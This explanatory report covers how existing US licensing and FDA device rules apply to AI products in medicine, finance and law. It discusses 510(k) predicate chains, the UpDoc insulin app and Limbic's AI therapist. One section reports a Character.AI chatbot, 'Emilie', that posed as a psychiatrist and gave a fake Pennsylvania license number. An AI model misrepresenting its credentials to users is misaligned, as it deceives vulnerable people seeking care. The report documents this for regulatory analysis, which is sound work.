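# How Existing Industry Licenses Apply to AI Companies in Medicine, Transport, Finance and Law

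## What a license covers and what it means to be grandfathered

In the United States, people and companies in medicine, transport, finance and law need legal permission before doing certain work or selling certain products. Legislatures and agencies wrote most of these licensing rules for human professionals, the firms that employ them and machines that a person operates. AI companies now sell into all four fields, and what the older rules require of them depends heavily on who the seller is.

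Suppose a hospital, a brokerage and a start-up each offer the same chatbot, and a user with a weak heart asks it whether he can afford to retire this year. The hospital already has permission to treat patients, but its lawyers would ask whether the chatbot's remarks about his heart count as care that a clinician has to oversee, and whether the software is a medical device that needs federal clearance. The brokerage has permission to deal in securities, but its lawyers would ask whether the remarks about his savings amount to a recommendation, for which the firm would be responsible. The start-up has neither permission and must find out whether it needs one, because if it does, it may be breaking the law each time the chatbot replies.

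There are real companies in all three positions. Hartford HealthCare, a Connecticut hospital system, added a chatbot called PatientGPT to its patient portal in March 2026, according to the American Hospital Association's *Hartford HealthCare Embraces AI with PatientGPT* (2026). Robinhood, a brokerage, began letting retail investors trade through AI agents in May, according to Cohen's *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (2026). Also in May, Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, over a chatbot that claimed to be a psychiatrist.

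### What a license attaches to

A license, in the broad sense, is any legal permission that someone needs before doing what the law otherwise forbids. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines the term nearly as broadly. Its definition, in the National Archives' copy, includes permits, certificates, approvals, registrations, memberships and exemptions written into law by Congress. A license may be tied to a person, a firm, a product, or an activity in a particular place.

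Doctors and lawyers hold their licenses as individuals. According to the law blog Health Law Advisor, state licensing boards admit doctors to practice, set policies for them and discipline them. State courts and bar authorities do much the same for lawyers. Rinehart (2026) writes in *Human-by-Law*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, that around a fifth of jobs require formal certification. He calls the occupational license the strongest form of exclusion because a machine cannot qualify for one by itself.

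A broker-dealer is a firm in the business of trading securities for customers or for itself, and it holds its license as a firm. It registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees securities markets, and joins the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces conduct rules for broker-dealers under the SEC's supervision. Individual brokers need qualifications too, but the firm is responsible for what happens under its registration, including what its software does. Rinehart notes that a broker-dealer must supervise its trading algorithms.

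The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical devices of more than low risk before anyone may sell them, and its permission covers a particular device for a stated use. The federal role is lighter for cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards for new vehicles and lets manufacturers certify their own compliance.

A taxi service needs permission to carry paying passengers in a particular place, and one city's permit usually isn't valid in the next city. A company with driverless taxis therefore deals with NHTSA about the vehicles and with a state or city about the rides.

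AI products often fit more than one of these categories. Law360 points out that states oversee the practice of medicine while the federal government regulates medical devices. Software that renews prescriptions could therefore count as a device, a practitioner, or both. The category affects safety because it determines what the regulator examines. A medical board tests what a doctor knows, while the SEC and FINRA look at a firm's finances, staff and supervision. The product license is the only one of the four kinds designed to require an examination of the software itself before the public can use it.

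### Four ways to act lawfully

An AI company can obtain the license. This is most practical when the license covers a product or a firm, since the company can submit its software to the FDA or register its own brokerage. When the license is issued to a person, the company has to employ people who hold it.

Many AI companies prefer to work through a licensed intermediary, a person or firm that uses the AI product under its own license and answers for the result. Hartford's chatbot came from such a collaboration with K Health, a clinical AI company. In finance, Cohen describes how Anthropic launched Claude for Financial Advisors in partnership with the brokerage Charles Schwab and others. Anthropic is also experimenting with Osaic, a firm with more than 10,000 advisers, on how to fit Claude into their work. Under this arrangement, the AI company doesn't have to apply for a license, and the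 customer has a person to complain to. But *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) points out that licensing regimes have no way to describe what a credential means when the substance of the work did not come from the person who holds it. For example, a doctor's signature used to show that the doctor had thought about the case, but now the doctor may only be accepting responsibility for the result.

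Regulators can also excuse a company from a rule through a standing exemption or a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes specific rules for selected companies for a limited time under supervision. Utah has used a sandbox to let AI renew certain prescriptions, over the objections of its medical licensing board. Enough states are trying or considering sandboxes that the Federation of State Medical Boards (2026) set up a workgroup in May on AI in medical practice, partly to help boards deal with them.

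The remaining option is to argue that the rule does not apply. Much consumer AI relies on some version of this argument. In finance, PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) describes regulations that assume a licensed adviser with a duty of care to the client. General chatbots have no such adviser, yet OpenAI says more than 200 million people a month use ChatGPT for financial guidance. OpenAI now lets users connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, as Anthropic has done with Claude since November. Both companies say their tools can read the accounts but cannot move money. This makes them less like brokerages, but it is less clear whether it also puts them outside the rules on investment advice.

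Health chatbots rely on disclaimers. The mental-health app Wysa states in its terms that it gives no medical advice or diagnoses. Pennsylvania's suit shows how this defense can fail. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator opened a free Character.AI account, searched for "psychiatry" and picked a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired all the time, and it brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked, it said it had a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number. The state's Medical Practice Act lets a court stop unlicensed practice without proof that anyone was harmed.

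Roee Amir and two co-authors, in The Hastings Center's *The Limits of Unauthorized Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, think no state medical board had previously used its medical practice law to sue over a chatbot. They doubt that the approach will reach far. Emilie, the chatbot in the suit, claimed to be a doctor, and companies have a strong incentive to train that claim out of their products. If a chatbot makes no such claim but still discusses symptoms and suggests exercises, a court would have to decide when its conversations count as practicing medicine. In mental health, treatment often consists of talk, and a chatbot lacks most of the outward signs that help with human practitioners, such as an appointment, a fee for the visit or a clinic. A company can therefore improve its legal position a good deal by removing the claim to be a doctor, without changing the advice its chatbot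 gives.

Some of the boards' enforcement powers are also outdated. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), for example, lists the power to order an unlicensed advertiser to disconnect the telephone number in the advertisement. The same boards can ask a court for an injunction, which is more useful against a website.

### Three meanings of grandfathering

Grandfathering ordinarily means letting those already in a field continue under the old terms when the rules change. New Orleans did this in 1972, when it banned pushcart food vendors from the French Quarter except for those who had worked there continuously for at least eight years. The US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1976.

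In *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act*, published in The Regulatory Review, Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke give three reasons why lawmakers exempt existing businesses from new rules. People invested in reliance on the old rules, so changing them can seem unfair. Refitting something old can cost more than building it properly from the start. And established companies will often drop their opposition to a law that spares them and burdens their future competitors. Revesz and Lienke find these reasons weaker than they sound, at least for the air pollution limits that Congress imposed on new coal plants after 1970 while exempting most existing ones. The exemption made old plants cheaper to keep than to replace, and by 2012 more than three-quarters of US coal capacity had outlived its expected 30 years. They also note that Congress managed to pass the Clean Water Act of 1972 even though it gave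 existing polluters a deadline instead of an exemption.

*Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) found that, thirty years after the rules came in, exemption made a boiler 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year and increased its use by about 800 hours annually. The exempt boilers would have emitted a third less under the rules for new ones. By the paper's rough estimate, the extra sulfur dioxide cost society up to $65 billion a year. Similarly, the Institute for Justice's *Why Licensing Fails* cites research in which workers exempted from a new licensing law earned the same higher wages as those who had to meet its requirements, because the law had reduced competition for both groups.

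People also use "grandfathered" for devices approved because they resemble older ones. Under the FDA's 510(k) clearance, a company may sell a new device because it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Gameiro, who leads a study of how the United States approves devices, told Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026) that more than 90% of AI medical devices came through this route, so flaws in older technology can carry over into newer devices. The FDA still reviews each new device, and a newcomer may compare its product with a competitor's, so the route is not limited to incumbents.

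"Grandfathered" is also used more loosely for an existing license that its holder extends to a new AI product without fresh review. For example, a registered broker-dealer that adds an AI trading agent relies on its existing registration. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee pressed the SEC's chairman about this in June and asked how accountable the AI's developers would be, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*.

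In October 2025, Harrison.ai, which makes software that reads medical scans, petitioned the FDA to exempt several types of radiology software from the 510(k) process. According to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*, the exemption would have let any manufacturer with at least one cleared product of the relevant type launch a similar one without a submission.

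The FDA denied a request to exempt radiology AI devices from 510(k) review on April 1, 2026. According to *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* in Becker's Hospital Review, the agency reasoned that performance varies between devices, false results are a risk, and monitoring after sale catches only some problems. The agency also rejected the premise that a past clearance proves a company's competence, writing that a clearance "may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient" in the processes behind its existing device, let alone those a future device would need (quoted in Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). It suggested that companies instead agree with the agency in advance on planned changes to a device.

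### Two claims about existing licenses

Critics of the present arrangement make two different complaints. One, common among technology investors and free-market research groups, is that existing licenses favor incumbents, the people and companies that held them before AI products arrived. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI was "already illegal" across most of the economy (Fortune, 2023), and his firm, a16z, complains that entrenched interests shut new companies out. He overstated the problem, since AI now reaches patients and investors under licenses that long predate it. But in the Hartford and Robinhood cases it reached them through an incumbent, roughly as his side would predict.

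A New York bill set off the same dispute. It would make a chatbot's operator liable for harm when the chatbot does something that would count as unlicensed practice if a human did it. A state senate committee passed it unanimously in early 2026. In Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026), Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute calls it "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst," and a Cato Institute fellow compares it to removing law books from libraries. The state's AFL-CIO, a federation of trade unions, supports the package that contains the bill. The bill's sponsor defends it as protection for the public, and she has described the whole package as protection for the workforce.

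Incumbents have similarly mixed motives. Osaic's president, Shannon Reid, told Cohen that she would never give her bank details to "a totally unregulated AI tool." She has a point about privacy, but her company also sells the regulated alternative. Schwab's chief executive says his firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts, which protects customers and also keeps outsiders away from them. Still, a license gives incumbents imperfect protection. Shares of Schwab and LPL Financial fell in September on fear of Meta's AI assistant, Muse, so at least some investors doubt that registration will keep the AI companies out.

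The other complaint, often made by patient-safety groups, bioethicists and some Democratic lawmakers, is that existing licenses shield risky deployment, because permission that regulators gave for something else lets AI reach the public without any test of the AI. For example, *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the nonprofit think tank National Center for Health Research, opposed Harrison.ai's petition. It argued that a clean record for one version of a device is little evidence about the next, which may be better or worse. It cited earlier software for reading mammograms, which hospitals adopted widely before anyone had good evidence that it helped patients. Later studies found more recalls and more false positives, with no clear reduction in deaths. The FDA had let those products onto the market, so their history is also a reason not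 to be complacent about review.

Licensing can be too strict and too lax at once, though the two complaints come from opposite political directions and people often treat them as rivals. If the FDA had granted Harrison.ai's petition, a company with a cleared product could have put new diagnostic software into hospitals without review, while a newcomer with better software would still have had to file and wait. The exemption would have protected the incumbent from competition and its software from scrutiny, two benefits that coal boilers had for decades.

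Disadvantages for unlicensed companies and public exposure to untested advice can also occur separately. New York's bill would put AI companies without a license at a disadvantage but would, if anything, reduce the amount of untested advice that reaches the public. The reverse happened with Emilie. Character Technologies had no medical license to extend, but the character still had about 45,500 user interactions by mid-April.

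## FDA clearance of AI devices by comparison with older devices

Most AI devices in American medicine reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the FDA compares a new device with one already on sale. Congress created this route in the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which gave the agency power to review most devices before they went on sale. Congress let unreviewed devices already in use stay on the market, and it let new devices join them if they were similar enough to an older one. This spared the makers of similar products a harder test than their established competitors had faced.

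The date May 28, 1976 still appears in the FDA's clearance letters. When the FDA (2025) cleared an insulin app called UpDoc, it found the app substantially equivalent to devices on sale before that date, or to devices it has since reclassified as not needing its strictest review. Smartphone apps did not exist in 1976, so the app is linked to older devices through a series of intermediate ones, each of which the FDA compared with an earlier device.

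### The test of substantial equivalence

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Makers of every device must register, follow manufacturing rules and report injuries. Most AI devices are in Class II, the moderate-risk class, which generally also requires 510(k) clearance. Class III devices carry the highest risk and need premarket approval, which requires the company to produce clinical evidence about the device itself. PAPNET, a system for rechecking Pap smears that most accounts treat as the first AI device, went through premarket approval in 1995, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

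A company can file a De Novo request for a low- or moderate-risk device that has no suitable predecessor. The FDA then decides whether general rules are enough for this new type of device or whether it needs special ones. If the agency grants the request, later companies can use the device as a point of comparison, or predicate.

A new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and either the same technology or different technology that does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A file that the FDA (2001) released on an early dosing calculator includes the form reviewers used to apply this definition, which has eleven yes-or-no questions. If the use and technology were the same and the company's description was precise enough, the reviewer could clear the device without performance data. If new technology could affect safety, the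 reviewer had to decide whether it raised a new type of safety question. If it did, the device failed the review. Otherwise, the company had to supply data showing that its device performed as well as the predicate.

The reviewer's judgment about what counts as a new type of question therefore determines whether a device can use this route. The form also had no question about whether the predicate worked well, and a new device only had to match it.

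### From a doctor's calculator to a talking app

UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, an insulin app from the Michigan company Hygieia that the FDA cleared in February 2019. Innolitics' *d-Nav System*, a copy of the agency's file, lists d-Nav's predicate as My Insulin Doser, a 2008 program for Palm handhelds, PCs and the web. Innolitics' *INTELLIGENT DOSING SYSTEM FOR INSULIN-MY INSULIN DOSER* lists that program's predicate as the 2001 dosing calculator, which also had a predicate.

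| Device | Cleared | Who used it | How data went in | Evidence in the public file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRxF Intelligent Dosing System | August 2001 | Trained clinicians, for any drug | By hand | Software testing, with the details withheld |
| My Insulin Doser | November 2008 | Patients at home, for insulin | By hand | Study in nursing homes; reading test with 55 people |
| d-Nav | February 2019 | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Phone keypad or linked glucose meter | Software and usability testing |
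| UpDoc | December 2025 | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Keypad, voice, chat or linked glucose monitor | Software, cybersecurity and usability testing |

Each comparison looks reasonable on its own, but the first and last devices are very different. In 2001 the FDA cleared a tool for professionals on the understanding that it was "not a substitute for clinical reasoning," and that no one should base a medical decision on its results alone. The 2008 version gave the same algorithm to patients. Its maker told the FDA that it had changed only two things, limiting the program to a single patient and to insulin. Both sound like restrictions, but the more important change was that the user no longer had medical training. By 2019, d-Nav was sending new doses to a patient's phone without the prescriber approving each one.

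The safety limits also changed. The first two programs warned the user when a calculated dose differed from the last one by more than 20%. d-Nav capped most dose changes at 20%. UpDoc also uses 20%, but as a default that the clinician may change.

Of the three later clearances, My Insulin Doser's came with a clinical study, while Hygieia's and UpDoc's did not. The study used the dosing formula to stabilize nursing-home residents switching from tablets to insulin, but the public summary gives no results. The main weakness of a predicate chain is that each company can cite the device before it while the underlying evidence gets older and more distant from the current product.

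The FDA classifies all four products under a rule written for "predictive pulmonary-function value calculators," which are devices that work out normal lung function from a formula. The label is odd but has practical consequences. When the FDA creates a device type through De Novo, it often writes detailed requirements for it. The lung-calculator rule has hardly any, as Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) points out, so a company that qualifies as a calculator avoids requirements that the agency might have written for a conversational device. (Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get clearance, and it presents this route as an opportunity.)

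### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

UpDoc is a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes. A clinician uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood sugar and the method for adjusting the dose. The patient reports readings, meals, missed doses and symptoms by typing, chatting or talking, and cloud software calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* states that the app is not for patients with type 1 diabetes.

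The FDA received the submission on September 29, 2025, and cleared the app 85 days later, on December 23. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until June 25, 2026, when it described the app as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT (UpDoc, 2026).

The public file does not show this. The FDA's letter and summaries never mention a language model, and they identify the part that talks to patients only as a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)." Two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service told Congress that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device. On the day of the announcement, Innolitics could not tell whether the company meant the December clearance or a newer one. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* and a commentary from the law firm Steptoe have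 since connected the announcement to the December clearance. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA plans to start tagging devices that contain language models, which would prevent this sort of confusion.

In Steptoe's description, a fixed algorithm chooses the dose and the language model handles the conversation. The algorithm is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose, and the clinician's plan sets its limits. The app does not diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports one that the plan covers, the app follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose. If the plan doesn't cover it, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician.

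These limits rule out the most frightening failure, in which a chatbot makes up an insulin dose. They don't prevent mistakes in what the model records. A patient might say that her sugar was 210 last night and 120 this morning, and the model might swap the two numbers. She might mention feeling shaky and sweaty, which can be signs of dangerously low blood sugar, and the model might not log that as a symptom. The algorithm would then work correctly but calculate the dose from wrong information. Innolitics also concludes that the greatest risk lies in these recording mistakes.

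The public evidence from UpDoc's submission for clearance doesn't show how often this happens. The company tested its software and cybersecurity and ran usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded from those studies that people could use the app without errors that would endanger them. Neither of the agency's summaries gives an error rate for the conversation, and the company's own summary reads "No clinical testing was performed."

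UpDoc's founders ran a randomized trial at Stanford from 2021 to 2022 of voice software that managed patients' long-acting insulin, and published the results in 2023. In its announcement, the company presents its product as following from that trial. But the trial ended before January 2024, when the company made its first public claims about language models and press reports said it was using GPT-4 and two Google products. The results are good evidence that patients can manage insulin by talking to software, but weaker evidence about the software now on sale.

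Reviewers use a form to decide whether a device belongs on the 510(k) route, and for UpDoc the deciding question was whether talking to the app raised a new type of safety question compared with typing into d-Nav. UpDoc argued that it did not, and the FDA agreed. There is a fair case for that answer, since patients also mistype numbers and the dosing software behind the conversation is of a familiar kind. The case against it is that a language model has to interpret what the patient says and can get it wrong, whereas a keypad records whatever she presses, so d-Nav could not fail in the same way.

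UpDoc's announcement also went well beyond the clearance, describing AI agents that adjust medications, help order lab tests and deliver care that used to require a licensed clinician. The FDA cleared only software that gives insulin instructions under a clinician's plan. Cleveland Clinic, UCSF Health and Allegheny Health Network are among the first health systems to sign up, and they will have to distinguish what the FDA cleared from what UpDoc described.

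UpDoc's product can now serve as a predicate itself. Another company with a conversational app could compare its app with UpDoc's and argue that the FDA has already accepted a talking interface.

### Changing a device after clearance

The FDA evaluates a device as it is on a particular date. The maker must normally file again if it later makes a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This process suits a surgical instrument better than software that its maker updates every few weeks.

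If the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan along with a device, the company can make the changes described in the plan without a new submission. The plan must also explain how the company will test the changes and what results they must achieve. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. IntuitionLabs reports that 30 of the 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about a tenth, had such a plan.

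UpDoc's plan has five categories of change (the FDA's summary gives the total as six but lists five). Some changes are cosmetic, such as new colors and icons, but others could affect treatment. The company may raise the maximum dose a clinician can set, revise the definitions of symptoms the system recognizes, and add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting. It may also offer the app in Spanish or Mandarin. Before any release, the new version must pass every automated test, and data imported from another source must match what the patient would have entered by hand. The dosing logic must remain deterministic.

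The published categories do not include replacing the language model. Companies that build on someone else's model are more likely to face this change than any other, because AI developers retire old versions. For changes outside the plan, UpDoc first judges for itself whether they affect safety enough to require a new submission. If it wrongly decides not to file, it is selling the device illegally, but the FDA might not find out for some time.

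The exemption that Harrison.ai sought would have relied on a company's past record, whereas under a predetermined change control plan the FDA still reviews the specific changes and the tests for them.

### An AI therapist without a clearance

Unpacked, from the London company Limbic, relies much more on its language model. An AI voice agent conducts 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by phone with Medicare patients who have depression or anxiety. Giese (2026), in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device*, considers it the first generative AI device on the American market to do substantial clinical work.

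Limbic is selling Unpacked without FDA clearance under a pilot program called TEMPO. Companies in the program may ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorization before sale, while they collect data on how their devices perform. Limbic is one of four companies taking part, MedTech Dive reports. Another is Dexcom, an established maker of glucose monitors. Limbic is expected to use its data to apply for a De Novo or 510(k) decision later.

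Human supervision provides some of the protection that FDA clearance otherwise would. Limbic employs licensed clinicians through an affiliated provider who review sessions, receive safety alerts during calls and can take over treatment. The service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80. Limbic relies on its clinicians' licenses for the therapy and on the FDA's forbearance for the software.

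The software places a general-purpose language model between two sets of programs. The first screens everything the patient says, sends anyone who seems at risk to a human, and gives the model strict instructions for its reply. The second checks the draft reply before the patient hears it.

Limbic published a randomized study of this design in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. The study assigned 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry to a single session with a human therapist, a language model alone, or the same model with Limbic's checks around it. Twenty-two clinicians scored the transcripts on a standard scale of therapeutic skill, without knowing which kind of therapist had produced each one. Models with the checks averaged 4.5, against 3.2 for models alone, and also scored higher than the human therapists. The four models tested had similar scores with the checks in place,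 which suggests that a company can replace the model without much loss of quality.

The study has important gaps. The scale measures how well a therapist conducts a session, and a skillful session may not make the patient better. The volunteers had one conversation each, while patients on Medicare will have many. The component tests were also less impressive than the main result. The program that detects suicidal thoughts or a risk of harm to others scored 0.69 on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. Limbic excludes patients who are suicidal when they enroll, but some people with depression become suicidal later, and the program and the supervising clinicians are their main protection.

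UpDoc was cleared and reached patients with no clinical testing in its submission, while Unpacked has a randomized study but has not been cleared. The difference makes some sense because the model in UpDoc takes down information, whereas the model in Unpacked provides the treatment and so needs much more evidence. Unpacked also has fewer older devices to be compared with. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports on a study of every AI device on the agency's list through 2025 and notes that none had gone through a psychiatry panel.

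The pilot weakens one defense of the existing system, that the FDA examines a medical product before patients use it. Giese reads Limbic's selection as a sign that the agency found the company's evidence sufficient for sale. But the FDA has not published what it reviewed, and forbearance does not involve the public finding of safety and effectiveness that a De Novo decision would. The agency also chooses which companies receive forbearance, so a competitor outside the pilot has to go through the ordinary process.

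### Recalls and missing trials

The FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of September 4, 2026, according to IntuitionLabs. The list is only a sample, because the agency compiles it by looking for AI terms in public summaries, so it can miss a device like UpDoc, whose summary never uses them. The study that AuntMinnie describes counted 1,430 devices through the end of 2025. Of these, 1,376 (96%) had come through 510(k), and most of the others were De Novo devices. More than three-quarters of the total were in radiology.

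Researchers have found little public clinical evidence for these devices. IntuitionLabs summarizes a review of all 691 devices listed as of October 2023. Only 1.6% (about 11) cited a randomized trial, and fewer than 1% reported patients' health outcomes. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, described a later study of 903 devices that also found study data missing for many of them.

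These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because they come from public summaries that the FDA warns leave out most of what companies submit. Many devices also don't need a randomized trial. For example, a company can validate software that measures the size of a heart on a scan by comparing its results with careful measurements by experts. The figure on patients' health is harder to dismiss, because a device can be accurate and still not help anyone.

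The same review found that companies had recalled 5.8% of the 691 devices, or about 40, mostly because of software defects. Without a matching figure for similar devices that don't use AI, it is hard to know whether this is high. The recall rate probably understates how many devices have serious faults. More than half of the AI devices that the FDA had authorized by October 2023 were less than three years old, so many faults may not have come to light. An AI device can also fail without anyone noticing, for example by missing a few more tumors than it should.

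UpDoc's summary addresses the risk of a flaw inherited from the predicate by stating that d-Nav has had no design-related recall. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only d-Nav, not the earlier devices in the chain of predicates.

### The case for the route

The 510(k) route lets the FDA handle a large and growing number of products. The agency authorized 331 AI devices in 2025, compared with fewer than two a year on average between 1995 and 2014. If it had required premarket approval with clinical trials for each one, many would never have reached patients, including some that work better than the devices they replaced. A new trial would also probably add little when a company changes the screen layout of a dose calculator or supports another brand of insulin.

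Clearance by comparison doesn't obviously protect incumbents either. UpDoc, a start-up that had raised $18 million, got its app to market by comparing it with a competitor's. Of the 740 companies with an authorized AI device, 502 have only one.

The comparison also discourages reckless designs. UpDoc had good reason to keep its language model away from dosing, because this kept its device close to d-Nav. Innolitics now advises other developers to put fixed clinical rules at the core and to keep the model's output away from final decisions unless they are willing to go through De Novo. A company that wants its model to diagnose patients or choose their treatment will struggle to find a predicate. In this respect the old rules have probably made the first conversational devices safer, even though nobody wrote those rules with AI in mind.

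Defenders also point to the controls that apply after sale. UpDoc's clearance letter lists the company's duties to report injuries, investigate defects and keep its marketing truthful. But these duties work best when a failure is visible and someone connects it to the device. If a patient's blood sugar drops after a wrong dose, her family may blame the insulin, her diet or the patient herself before anyone checks the app's records.

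The FDA seems to share some of this doubt, which was one of its reasons for refusing the radiology exemption. In September 2025 it asked the public how best to measure how AI devices perform in actual use, and Congress has since ordered it to report on whether it needs new powers to do so. Even so, in an August 2026 discussion paper, the agency raised the possibility of accepting more uncertainty about generative AI devices before they are sold in return for closer monitoring afterward.

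## Health software and chatbots outside the device rules

A company needs the FDA's permission for its software only if the software is a medical device, and that depends largely on what the company intends it for. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress removed several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including patient records, programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and some programs that help doctors make decisions. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its rules against certain products that meet the definition, a practice called enforcement discretion. As a result, a lot of software gives medical information without FDA review.

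### Software that advises doctors

*Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, by FDA officials Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists four conditions and requires decision-support software to meet all four to fall outside the definition of a device. The software must not process medical images, or signals and patterns from a lab test or sensor. It must work with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or published guidelines. It must support or offer recommendations to a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

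A doctor might use a calculator to estimate a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and the result of a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. These inputs are ordinary medical information. A single blood pressure reading does not count as a pattern, although a continuous stream of readings would. The doctor can review the basis for the score if the maker explains it properly.

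In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that a risk score is not a recommendation. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) explains that the agency treated a risk score for a particular disease as a specific diagnostic output, which went beyond supporting the doctor's decision, so the calculator was a device under that guidance.

The FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and dropped the sentence about risk scores. The agency still holds that software giving one specific output fails the condition on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA (2026) does not intend to enforce the device rules. Its first example is the heart-risk calculator, which the maker can now sell without filing anything, even though it is probably still a device in law. Gonzalez and Newberger could not see why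 the agency did not read the condition more broadly. A broader reading would have given developers the same result, but under the current policy the FDA can start enforcing the rules if it changes its mind.

Small changes to the calculator would bring it back under the device rules. The FDA will regulate it if it predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to check the reasoning. It will also do so if the calculator uses genetic data with no established relevance. The guidance accepts software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant, so the permitted time frame seems to begin somewhere between a day and three months. A company whose software predicts a week ahead therefore cannot be sure whether the rules apply.

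Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the old guidance, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that the FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote and had held back useful software. The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The agency did not seek public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes of this size. They agree that the FDA had sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

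The FDA's new policy leaves much of the checking to doctors, which is a reasonable cause for worry. The agency recommends that makers tell doctors how they built the algorithm, what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies, but nobody at the agency has to read this material before the product goes on sale. In the guidance, the FDA also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too much, and a doctor with twenty patients to see is not well placed to assess a validation study.

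The change also affects language models. In Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute gives the example of software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a specific diagnosis. The FDA would previously have regulated this software, and Lotter thinks the new policy "opens the door for many LLM use cases." He also warns that the doctor might not catch a wrong recommendation. Software that reads the scan itself is still a device, so most products on the FDA's AI list are unaffected.

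Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* points out that the guidance classifies tools by purpose, regardless of how they work. A formula and a language model that do the same job therefore get the same treatment, although a doctor can recalculate a formula but cannot retrace a language model's answer. It may help that the FDA will still regulate software that bases a diagnosis on information nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources. A general model trained on much of the internet would struggle to show that its information comes from such sources, while one that works only from named clinical guidelines might be able to.

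### Wellness products

The FDA has a separate policy for products that promote general health, such as sleep trackers and relaxation apps. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on January 6, covers products that pose a low risk to users and that their makers intend only for general wellness. The agency does not intend to examine whether such products are devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, Congress excluded software that only encourages a healthy lifestyle, while the FDA has discretion over software that links a healthy lifestyle to a chronic disease.

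Coverage under the policy depends heavily on wording. A company may say that its app teaches relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help people live well with anxiety. If it says that the same app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer covers the app. The FDA also looks at what the product does and excludes anything that gives treatment guidance or prompts a specific medical action. It adds that coverage does not mean anyone has shown the product to be safe or effective.

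The revision also extended the policy to some wearables that estimate blood pressure or blood glucose without piercing the skin. The FDA had earlier warned the wearable maker WHOOP that measuring blood pressure was inherently a medical purpose. These products may now suggest seeing a doctor, provided they do not call the reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people, since a device can suggest they see a doctor without telling them why.

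They also describe an advantage large companies had that did not come from holding a license. Apple, Garmin and Google had long sold watches with unregulated heart-rate monitors, while smaller, more cautious companies asked the FDA about similar products and learned that theirs were devices. The new policy may treat the two groups more equally, though by removing review for both.

### One language model in three settings

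Suppose three companies build products on the same language model. The first sells its product as a medical device, the second sells to doctors, and the third runs a chatbot that anyone can use. Each product has to respond to a man who has had dizzy spells for several weeks.

| Setting | Who reviewed it before use | Who must check the answer | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
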